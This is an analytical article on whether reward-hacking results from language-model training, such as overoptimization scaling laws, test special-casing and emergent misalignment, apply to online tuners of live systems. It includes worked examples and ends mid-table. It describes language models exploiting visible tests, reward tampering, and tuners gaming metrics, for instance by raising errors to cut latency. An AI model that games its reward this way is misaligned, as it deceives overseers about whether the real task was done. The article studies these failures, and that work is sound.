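# Do reward-hacking results from language-model training apply to the online tuning of deployed systems?

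## What is an online tuner, and what would it mean for a result to transfer?

Most large software systems and many machines have settings, which engineers call *knobs*, that operators can change during operation. Examples include the memory limit for a database's cache, the interval between a job scheduler's decisions, and the target water temperature in a cooling plant. Good values depend on the hardware and the workload, both of which change, and a large service may have hundreds of knobs, so operators rarely find the best values by hand. An *online tuner* is a program that repeatedly changes the settings of a running system and uses measurements from that system to choose the next settings.

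The number that a tuner tries to maximize is its *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true objective*, which is whatever the people running the system want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. Much of the recent evidence on it comes from training language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, including three well-known results. When training heavily optimizes a language model's answers for the score given by a *reward model* (a network trained to predict human preference), their true quality first rises and then falls, along curves regular enough to fit with formulas. Coding models sometimes write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem, which is called *test special-casing*. Models that learn one narrow form of cheating can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which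 researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

These results might apply to a tuner, since it also maximizes a number. There is little direct evidence on this, because published accounts of deployed tuners mostly report gains in speed or energy use, and few include a check for reward hacking.

### The tuning loop

Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025), in *TUNA*, describe a short loop that most modern tuners share. On a live system it has five steps:

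1. The tuner observes the system. Some tuners receive only the last reward, while others also receive sensor readings or a description of the workload.
2. It chooses a value for each knob and applies the values.
3. It waits while the system does its ordinary work under the new settings.
4. It receives a measurement of how well the system did.
5. It updates its *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and starts again.

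*OPPerTune* (Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues), which describes a tuning service at Microsoft, calls one pass through the loop a round. A round may last an hour or a day in that setting, and five minutes in a cooling plant. The tuner has black-box access, meaning that it is given neither the application's code nor any information on how the application computes its performance metric. The *measurement pipeline* is everything between an event in the system and the reward number (sensors, logs, filters, time windows and averages). A black-box tuner's only feedback is the output of that pipeline.

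Some tuners run this loop offline. Engineers replay a workload on test machines, search for the best settings there, and then copy them to production. Freischuetz and colleagues note that support teams and customers generally prefer to start this way, because online tuners can change only knobs that need no restart and must avoid settings that could take the service down. *GPTuner* (2023), a database tuner, also works offline because one bad configuration could crash an online service. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (2022) addresses online tuning, using 40 database knobs that can change without a restart, and counts unsafe recommendations and system failures as well as completed transactions. Researchers have made many of their measurements of tuners offline, so any conclusions about live tuning drawn from those measurements are inferences.

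### Three kinds of tuner

The simplest tuners are *bandit* algorithms, which learn the reward only of the setting they have just tried. *SelfTune* (Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) describes one that tunes WLM, a Microsoft scheduler that runs background tasks, such as indexing, on the same machines that serve users' email and documents. At a fixed interval, WLM checks the load on processor, disk, memory and network. If all four have room to spare, it raises the number of background tasks allowed to run at once by one; if any is overloaded, it halves that number. SelfTune adjusts only the length of the interval, once a day and separately on each machine. At the time of the paper, it ran on about a third of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines.

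Its algorithm, Bluefin, keeps a current value w for the knob (or a list of values, if there are several knobs). In each round it draws a random direction u of length 1, and the scheduler runs with the value w + δu, where δ is a small fixed step. When the reward r arrives, Bluefin replaces w with w + (η/δ)·r·u, where η sets the size of the update. With a single knob, u is either +1 or −1. If larger values of the knob earn more reward, the moves up will be bigger than the moves down, and on average w follows the slope of the reward. The only other parts of the method are rounding and range limits. Even so, the tuned values vary widely. Two clusters started from the same default of six seconds. The median machine ended near ten minutes in the cluster where disks were the bottleneck, and near two and a half seconds in the one where processors were.

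*Bayesian optimization* does the same job but draws on all its past measurements. *DOT* (2026), another database tuner, describes the usual sequence. The tuner fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model of the metric, to those measurements. A formula called an acquisition function then uses the surrogate to pick the next setting, typically by weighing a good predicted value against the chance of learning something new. The tuner tries that setting, adds the result to its data and repeats the process. Karthikeyan and colleagues consider this a poor fit for live systems because the surrogate describes one fixed reward function, while real workloads shift from hour to hour. Somashekar and colleagues make a similar objection. (The two teams overlap and both propose a bandit method instead, so they are not neutral, but the difficulty with shifting workloads is real.) For reward hacking, bandits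 and Bayesian optimizers can be grouped together because both search a space of numbers and use no other information about the system.

A more complex kind of tuner is a small neural network trained by *reinforcement learning*, that is, by trial, reward and adjustment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a tuner on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the tuner reads 50 values from the plant and chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. The method resembles one that already controlled cooling in Google's data centers, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that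 neural models later tuned cooling set points in hyperscale data centers.

The networks are tiny compared with language models, with 128 units in each hidden layer. Ten of them, trained from different random starting points, predict energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits. At each step the program generates up to 100,000 candidate settings, discards those with a predicted violation, and usually takes the one with the lowest μ + σ, where μ is the average predicted energy use and σ is the disagreement among the ten networks. In 5% of steps it explores instead, and disagreement then counts in a candidate's favor. The team retrained the networks every day. The policy is the search over the networks' predictions; there is no separate policy network. In three-month live tests, with the tuner and the existing controller alternating daily, energy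 use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These were trials, not permanent installations, so we can learn little from them about what such a tuner does over years.

The newest kind of tuner uses a language model to propose settings. *GPTuner* uses one to extract knowledge from database manuals, which then guides a Bayesian search. *MCTuner* (2025) also uses a language model to steer its exploration. Unlike other tuners, these start with a great deal of knowledge from text.

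### Proxy, objective and the ways they come apart

SelfTune has an unusually clear proxy and objective. On two of its test clusters, the proxy reward was the grant ratio, the share of submitted background tasks that the scheduler ran that day. The people who write those tasks care more about how many finish successfully in a day. Karthikeyan and colleagues kept this number out of the reward and used it as a check. It rose by 15% to 20% in several clusters, so on this measure the proxy and the objective moved together. But the scheduler exists to keep background work from slowing down users' own tasks, which the grant ratio does not measure. The closest published figure is the share of time in which a machine's resources were neither overloaded nor idle. It showed no statistically significant change in the two clusters tuned on the grant ratio, which is reassuring but does not show what users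 experienced.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In tuning terms, some change of the knobs improves the metric but makes the service worse. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the two other rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen. The paper also proves that a proxy can almost never be unhackable when every possible policy is available, though unhackable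 proxies are possible more often when the set of policies is finite.

The definition concerns what is possible, so a hackable proxy does no harm if the tuner never reaches the settings where the proxy and the true objective diverge. *Overoptimization* occurs when the tuner does reach them, and the proxy keeps rising while the true objective rises at first and then falls.

Long before tuners existed, economists knew the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how language-model evaluations fail, uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the problem into four types. The tuning examples below are hypothetical.

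| Type | What goes wrong | Example in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the best of many noisy scores also picks the luckiest | The winning setting had its trial in a quiet hour and is slower from then on |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks far outside it | A tuner whose reward is the cache hit rate grows the cache until the machine runs short of memory and pages slow down |
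| Causal | The proxy accompanied the goal without producing it | Short queues used to go with fast service, so the tuner lowers the queue limit; the server turns requests away and works no faster |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the proxy | A team splits its work into thousands of tiny tasks because the scheduler's tuner earns its reward by the share of tasks it starts |

Of the four types, only the regressional one has anything like a measurement on tuners. Freischuetz and colleagues tuned a database on cloud machines and found that as many as 63.3% of the configurations that looked best during tuning could lose 30% or more of their performance on deployment. This looks partly like the regressional type, in which the winning configurations scored well by luck, but some configurations are also unstable and make the database take different code paths from one run to the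 next. The tuning was also offline. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against assigning a drop in performance to one of the four types without evidence of the mechanism.

Goodhart types describe how a proxy diverges from a goal. Sorting cases by what the optimizer does to get its reward is also useful, because "reward hacking" covers at least four different activities.

*Exploiting a learned reward* means finding inputs that a trained reward model scores wrongly. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp, so the reward model scored a grasp that never happened. Most tuners receive a measured number and have no reward model to exploit. They may still have a surrogate model or a value network, and a search over its predictions will tend to find its mistakes. This is one reason the cooling tuner has a disagreement penalty.

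*Exploiting visible tests* requires a fixed set of checks that the optimizer can satisfy directly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which frontier language models exploited such checks instead of doing the intended task. A tuner that always runs on the same benchmark workload faces a comparable set of checks.

*Manipulating the execution environment* means changing the process that produces the number. When an agent interferes with a sensor or with the memory that holds its reward, researchers call this reward tampering. A tuner with a few numeric knobs can do this only if one of them affects the measurement pipeline, for instance by controlling which requests the logging system records. Skalse and colleagues point out that the line between tampering and ordinary gaming is blurry.

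*Neglecting unmeasured quality* happens when the optimizer improves what the reward measures and something it leaves out gets worse, with no trick involved. This seems the most likely problem for ordinary tuners, and the cooling project shows how hard it is to rule out. Energy use doesn't measure comfort or wear on the machinery, so the team added limits to protect them, 59 on the settings and 24 on the plant's readings. According to Luo and colleagues, facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable but found it very difficult to list all the limits in advance. In practice, most of the problems the team describes came from limits that were too tight or contradicted each other. A missing limit would be harder to notice because it would not show up in the data.

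### An example service

Somashekar and colleagues illustrate their tuner with a web application, using its hourly P95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, as the reward. As a test case, suppose a simplified version has two knobs. The *request timeout* is the longest time the server will spend on a request before returning an error. The *cache size* is the amount of memory in which the server keeps copies of finished pages so that it does not have to build them again. Once an hour, the tuner receives the negative of the P95 latency as its reward, so that lower latency means higher reward. It then sets both knobs for the next hour.

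In this set-up, the clock stops when the server sends any reply, including an error message. The reward covers only speed, but users also want complete, correct and current pages, with reasonable memory use. A shorter timeout can therefore improve the reward by turning slow pages into errors. A larger cache can improve it legitimately, by saving work, but old copies then survive for longer and other programs on the machine have less memory. An operator might add a *guardrail metric*, such as the error rate. The system monitors this metric without optimizing it, and stops or reverses a change if the metric worsens.

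### Four senses of "transfer"

A result about language models could carry over to this service in some ways but not others.

The *phenomenon* may transfer, in that the latency figure could improve month after month while users get worse service. Showing this on a real tuner would require tracking the proxy and independently measuring the true objective over the same period, as in the SelfTune study.

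The two curves could look alike on a graph and still have different *mechanisms*. When a language model overoptimizes a reward model, it exploits errors in the reward model's predictions. In the web service, the latency clock may be accurate, and the fault may be in the choice of what to time.

Transferring a *numerical law* is more demanding still. The scaling laws for reward models express the true reward as a function of *KL divergence*, which measures, in units called nats, how far a policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy. For a tuner that applies one definite timeout at a time, it is not obvious which two distributions to compare, and it is even less clear whether the same formula would fit.

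*Remedies* may transfer even where the law does not. A guardrail on the error rate works whether or not anyone understands why errors went up. But collecting more human judgments to repair a reward model does not help a system that has no reward model.

### What is different about a tuner

Five structural differences could decide these questions, and each of them is less absolute than it first appears.

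Tuners often have only a few knobs. SelfTune has one and the cooling plant has 12, while a language model picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands. But even a few knobs can allow many combinations. With only four values for each continuous knob, the cooling plant has about ten million, before its limits remove most of them. Some tuners also have many more knobs, such as the 217 parameters of the benchmark application in the OPPerTune study.

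An online tuner's reward is measured on the live system, whereas a language model in training is often rewarded according to another network's prediction. A wrong estimate of a setting's effect is therefore tested against live data as soon as the tuner tries that setting. But the reward is still only the output of the measurement pipeline, often averaged over an hour or a day.

Tuners act in a real environment, where mistakes have physical or commercial consequences that people may notice. The cooling team had no accurate simulator and collected only about 300 data points a day from each plant. If the tuner broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, the plant automatically switched back to its old controller, but a safeguard like this covers only the things someone thought to limit.

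Tuners have no pretrained knowledge unless they are built on language models. Bluefin's model of the scheduler is one number per knob, and the cooling networks started from random weights and learned from one building's records. Neither model could represent what a test, a user or cheating is, whereas a language model has been trained on text about all three.

Finally, tuners make small updates over a long period. A language model is trained in a concentrated period, and its developers usually fix its weights before release. SelfTune changes its knob once a day and needs about 20 rounds to settle, but its step sizes never shrink to zero, because the engineers wanted it to keep adapting. It therefore keeps tuning through changes in hardware and workload that its designers did not foresee, and a reward that was a fair proxy in the first month may no longer be one by the thirtieth.

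## Do the scaling laws of overoptimization hold for a tuner that measures its reward live?

The scaling laws describe a language model trained against a fixed reward model, whereas an online tuner measures the running system again in every round. New measurements can correct some of the errors behind the laws but not others, so whether the laws hold for the tuner depends on what each term in the formulas represents.

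### The curves for a fixed reward model

Plotting true quality against the amount of optimization requires judgments on a very large number of answers, and human judgments at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (learned weights) and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

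The team optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at each step. In both cases, the team measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the initial one by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n (with natural logarithms, as throughout this section), which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

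With the gold reward R set to zero at the start, the curves followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the rate at which true quality improves with distance, and β is the rate at which that improvement shrinks. The gain in the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The gain in the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these zero points, the optimized model is worse than the one the team started with. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small distances.

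One of the proxies, with 12 million parameters, scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, it gave the highest score to a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it gave the highest score to a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single question vary erratically, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

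The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

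The size of the language model mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tried only these two sizes, and they note that other researchers have found abrupt changes in some reinforcement-learning environments. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

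The hump in these curves also appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and in runs allowed to move far from the initial model, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a formula quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, to about the same degree. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either exact formula. All these experiments use a fixed set of preference data, which the optimizer exploits more and more as it moves away from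 the answers in that set.

### How far a given amount of feedback goes

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their rule, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and K is how far, in nats, the policy may move from its starting point.

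The argument for the law assumes that the true reward of each possible answer is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the most they can do is identify the best of those 2M. The KL budget sets a separate limit, because a policy that may move K nats can choose the best of roughly e^K answers, for a gain of about σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits determines the gain.

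The paper also proves that a simple procedure comes close to this bound. The procedure ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair once. The logarithm of a number's square root is half the logarithm of the number itself, so the gain falls short of the upper limit by a factor of about √2. Noisy comparisons do not change the form of the law, because each answer is compared with many others and the errors average out.

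To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimization, so the law describes the gain at the best stopping point, not the effect of optimizing past it. √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance in the peak gain with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

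This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply. Over the tested range, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. But the fits test only how the formula depends on M, and plain log M fits almost as well. The Gaussian assumption is also an idealization. The team plotted the gold rewards of all the answers to four questions, and the distributions were visibly skewed.

A tuner's task looks much like this one. It has to choose from a set of configurations of unknown value, with imperfect information about some of them. If the configurations' values were independent Gaussian draws, going from 100 configurations to 10,000 would double the logarithm of their number and raise the expected best gain by roughly half.

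However, the theory assumes that someone chose the pairs to compare before seeing any results. A Bayesian optimizer or a bandit uses each reading to decide what to try next, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Settings are also not independent draws. A cache of 1,000 megabytes performs much like one of 1,010, so a hundred neighboring values give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a good result. The law is most plausible for a tuner that tries unrelated configurations at random, and nobody has fitted it to one that changes a setting step by step.

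### Distance for a tuner

Both laws measure optimization by KL divergence, which does not carry over well to numeric knobs. It has a sensible value for a short list of candidates, but for a knob it depends on how finely an engineer divides the range. If the reference policy picks one of 100 settings at random, a tuner that always uses one particular setting is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away from it. If the engineer divides the same range into 10,000 steps, the same choice is 9.2 nats away, although the system behaves exactly as before.

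The KL divergence can't usefully measure how far SelfTune's algorithm, Bluefin, has moved from its starting point. With one knob, Bluefin tries only w + δ and w − δ. Once w has moved, those two values will usually differ from the two it started with, and the KL divergence between distributions with no values in common is infinite. An engineer could plot results against the change in the knob or the number of rounds instead, but couldn't use α and β from a language model on that axis.

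Even within language-model training, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. A tuning team could draw the same plot if it measured the true objective separately.

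### Fresh measurements and the β term

Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart effects. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Developers commonly respond by collecting new judgments on the current model's answers and retraining the reward model.

The reinforcement-learning law gives an estimate of what this is worth. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. One stage covers d/k and adds

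(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up the k stages gives

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with using a single reward model, retraining adds β d log k and leaves the α term unchanged. The derivation assumes that α and β are the same at every stage and that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, are additive. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum k, because the law fails over very short distances.

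There must be such a limit because, in this formula, the curve with k stages peaks k times as far out and k times as high as the original, so unlimited retraining would bring unlimited gains. A tuner that gets a new measurement in every round has a very large k. The derivation suggests that frequent measurement should reduce this kind of overoptimization, but we can't use it to estimate how much a tuner would gain.

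In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining directly on small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They ran four rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold scores fell below zero, while those of fourth-round policies stayed positive if each round had started again from the original model.

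That condition matters because the derivation assumes each stage continues from the last. In the experiment, restarting from the original model worked best. When the team carried over a policy that had already overoptimized, later rounds often failed to repair it, partly because its answers had become less varied and left little to select from. The results support the direction of the β d log k estimate but do not test its size.

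A simple tuner should recover more easily. Bluefin has no reward model whose errors could grow with distance, so it has no counterpart to β in this sense. Its updates tend to move the knob back once the metric gets worse, and because its steps never shrink, it cannot lose variety the way Wolf and colleagues' policies did. These conclusions follow from how the algorithm works, but no experiment has pushed a live bandit tuner far enough to check them.

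### Choosing the luckiest setting

The other part of Gao and colleagues' account is regressional Goodhart, in which the winning score is partly due to luck. They measure it from α, as the amount by which true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start. In their derivation, retraining the reward model does not reduce it.

If each reading is a true gain plus an independent error, with variances σ² and τ² and averages of zero, the expected true gain behind a reading x is

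x · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The formula is exact when gains and errors are both normally distributed. Suppose a tuner tries 100 unrelated settings once each. Their true gains over the current setting average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2%. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24%. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's reading averages about 5.6%. True gains account for a fifth of the variance in the readings (1/(1 + 4)), so the winner's true gain averages a fifth of its reading, or about 1.1%.

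The tuner must average four independent readings of each setting to halve the error. The table compares this with other ways of running the search.

| Settings tried | Readings of each | Error after averaging | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 400 | 1 | 2% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 4 | 1% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

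The second and third rows each use 400 readings. Repeating measurements leads to a better setting but a smaller measured gain, so an operator who compared the two searches by measured gain would choose the wrong one.

In all four rows the true gain is positive, and it would keep rising slowly if the tuner tried more settings. Noise of this kind makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can never cause overoptimization, where the true reward falls as the proxy rises. Their result depends on the noise having a well-behaved distribution, which is not always the case in real systems.

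Freischuetz and colleagues ran 30 separate tuning runs on a PostgreSQL database and copied the best configuration from each to ten new cloud machines. Thirteen of the 30 were unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their performance. The cause was PostgreSQL's query planner, which chooses how to carry out each query. For one query, it predicted that two plans would take almost the same amount of work, although one took about a hundred times longer than the other. Under some configurations, tiny differences between machines were enough to make the planner choose the slow plan. The amount of noise therefore depended on the configuration, and a single lucky trial could make an unstable one look excellent.

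When some settings are noisier than others, more search can lower the true gain. Suppose the true gains are the same as before, but the measurement error is 1% for nine settings in ten and 5% for the tenth. With ten settings, the winner's average measured gain is about 3.3% and its average true gain about 0.8%. With 100 settings, the measured gain rises to about 7.9% while the true gain falls to about 0.4%, because the winner is now nearly always an unstable setting that had a lucky trial. This overoptimization occurs without a reward model or any error in the metric's definition. If the tuner knew how noisy each setting was and ranked settings by their expected true gain, it would usually pick a stable one, and the true gain would be about 1.7%.

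The PostgreSQL tuning was offline. When a live tuner such as SelfTune adjusts each machine separately, differences between machines no longer cause errors, but changes over time still do. *DarwinGame* (2025), a study of tuning in shared cloud environments, reports that interference from other programs changes between trials, so existing tuners rank configurations incorrectly. Noise also slows the search. When Freischuetz and colleagues added 5% noise to the readings from a database on isolated machines, the tuner needed 100 trials to reach the performance it reached in 40 without the added noise.

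The damage also depends on how the tuner uses its readings. A tuner that permanently keeps the setting with its best reading gets the full effect. If it continues to measure that setting, the 5.6% will shrink toward 1.1%, and the tuner can then switch to another. Bluefin doesn't select the setting with the best reading. In its updates, errors unrelated to the random direction of the step average out to zero. Noise makes the knob wander, which does its own harm, but doesn't bias it toward settings whose readings were good by chance.

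The broadest measurements of selection on noise come from a neighboring field, the search for good training settings for machine-learning models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed search records from seven earlier studies. Each record contained the validation score that guided the search and a score on separate test data. They define *overtuning* as how much worse the final choice does on the test data than an earlier choice that the search dropped for one with a better validation score. They left out runs in which the search had barely improved on the starting configuration. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

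Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect leveled off. Larger datasets and repeated validation made overtuning rarer and milder, as the worked example would suggest. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more likely but less severe, possibly because its surrogate model smooths out the noise. Schneider and colleagues also suggest choosing the final configuration by the surrogate's estimate instead of the best single score, although this method was not used in the runs they analyzed.

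The comparison with live tuning is imperfect because these searches often score every configuration on the same small validation set, so repeating a test gives no new information. A live tuner gets new traffic each time and can average out its errors if it waits long enough and the workload doesn't change.

### When a surrogate acts like a frozen reward model

Bayesian optimizers and the neural cooling tuner can exploit errors in the models they search, much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model.

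The closest match to Gao and colleagues' set-up, with numeric designs in place of answers, is offline model-based optimization. Engineers fit a surrogate to a fixed set of past results and search it for the best design without running new trials. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) notes that the surrogate stays fixed after training and may be accurate only near its training data. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, warns that the search may exploit the surrogate's errors in regions where there are no data.

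A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be useless for finding the minimum. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of this. In one, Balkanski and Singer constructed a family of functions with values between 0 and 1. Each function is easy to minimize by querying it, and a reasonable number of random samples is enough to learn it accurately on average. But no method that uses only those samples can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples don't reveal the function in the small region that contains the best point.

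Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard search methods, the surrogate needs to be accurate only at the points the search visits. Bayesian optimization collects data at many of those points. *Diversity By Design* (2025) points out that offline optimization cannot query the true reward during the search. If the surrogate overestimates a setting, a Bayesian tuner tries that setting, gets a poor reading and corrects the estimate. An underestimate may last much longer, because the tuner is unlikely to try a setting with a low estimate. The operator then misses a possible gain, but the tuner has not exploited the error.

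A surrogate becomes more like a frozen reward model the longer the search relies on it without a correction. Offline tuning is the extreme case if engineers deploy the predicted best configuration without testing it. The cooling tuner that Luo and colleagues describe lies in between. It makes a decision every five minutes and retrains its networks daily, so up to 288 decisions could rest on the same networks. If the prediction errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate among 100,000 candidates would be more than four standard deviations. Similar candidates share most of their error, so the actual overestimate is probably much smaller, and the tuner's disagreement penalty reduces it further. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much of the predicted saving came from such errors. They calculated the savings they reported from energy readings, so prediction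 errors could not have inflated them.

Karthikeyan and colleagues object to surrogates because workloads change. A changing workload has a similar effect even if the tuner refits its surrogate after every reading. Most of the data may come from last month's traffic, so the predictions for today's traffic are partly extrapolation until enough new readings arrive.

### The gap between the metric and the objective

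The analysis so far treats the gold reward, or the true value of the metric, as what people want. Gao and colleagues state that this is the main limitation of their study. They measure the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what the labelers intended. For instance, labelers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

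For a tuner, the corresponding gap lies between the metric and the true objective. A reading then has three parts:

reading = true gain + metric gap + noise.

The metric gap is how much a setting improves the metric without improving what the operators want. In the example web service, a timeout that turns slow pages into errors produces such a gap, and the drop in latency is real and repeatable. If the tuner measures latency a thousand times, it removes almost all the noise but leaves the gap unchanged.

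The earlier arithmetic gives the same result if the 2% error is a metric gap unrelated to the true gain instead of random error. With 100 settings and true gains that have a standard deviation of 1%, the winner again has a measured gain of 5.6% and a true gain of 1.1%. Taking four readings of each setting, or even four thousand, changes neither figure.

In practice, the metric gap and the true gain may well be related, because some settings improve the metric by damaging the service. Suppose their correlation is −0.8. With perfect measurement, the winning setting improves the metric by about 3.4% but makes the true objective about 1.1% worse. Adding back the random error of 2% nearly halves the expected loss, to about 0.6%, because the tuner becomes worse at finding settings that exploit the gap.

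A rise and fall like the one in the scaling laws can therefore appear on a live system without any error in a learned model. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some features people care about. Under certain conditions, optimizing that proxy leads to unlimited loss regardless of the optimization method, along curves very similar to those for reward models. A tuner's settings have limits, so its losses would usually be bounded, but the operators of the web service could not tell from the latency readings that they had passed the peak. They would have to measure something else, such as the share of requests that return a complete page.

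## Does having only a few knobs prevent reward hacking?

A tuner with only a few knobs can still hack its reward. Experiments on simulated controllers show reward hacking with as few as three actions, and in the example web service two settings are enough. Still, a tuner with one or two knobs seems less likely to find a harmful option than a language model, which can choose among so many possible answers that some will exploit almost any flaw in its reward. A short menu of settings also limits the damage a tuner can do and lets engineers check every option in advance.

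### What the hackability theorem guarantees

The formal argument for limiting a tuner to a small set of policies comes from Skalse and colleagues' work on hackable rewards. A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if they all earn the same amount, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically. Neither case helps an engineer much, because a trivial reward gives a tuner nothing to learn from and an equivalent one must capture everything that affects the true ranking. A useful proxy would score some policies as equal when the true reward ranks them differently, but would never rank a pair in the opposite order.

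Their first theorem rules out such a proxy for large sets of policies. If a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if the probability of every action can vary a little in any direction), any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some randomness, meets this condition. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a linear function of its *visit counts*, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently, some small change to a policy will raise one and lower the other.

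The second theorem covers finite sets. For any environment, any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, and any reward R₁, there is a non-trivial reward R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, since two points always lie on a line. If the true objective favors one of two settings, a non-trivial metric either ranks them correctly or reverses their order.

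A tuner that must choose one of 64 fixed configurations and keep it has a finite set of policies, so the second theorem applies. The theorem guarantees that some simplified metric is safe, but not that the operator's metric is. The 64 configurations form 2,016 pairs, and the metric is hackable if it ranks even one pair in the opposite order from the true objective.

The guarantee also disappears if the tuner can divide its time between settings. Suppose a menu has three settings, and both the metric and the true objective rank them A, B, C:

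| Policy | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|
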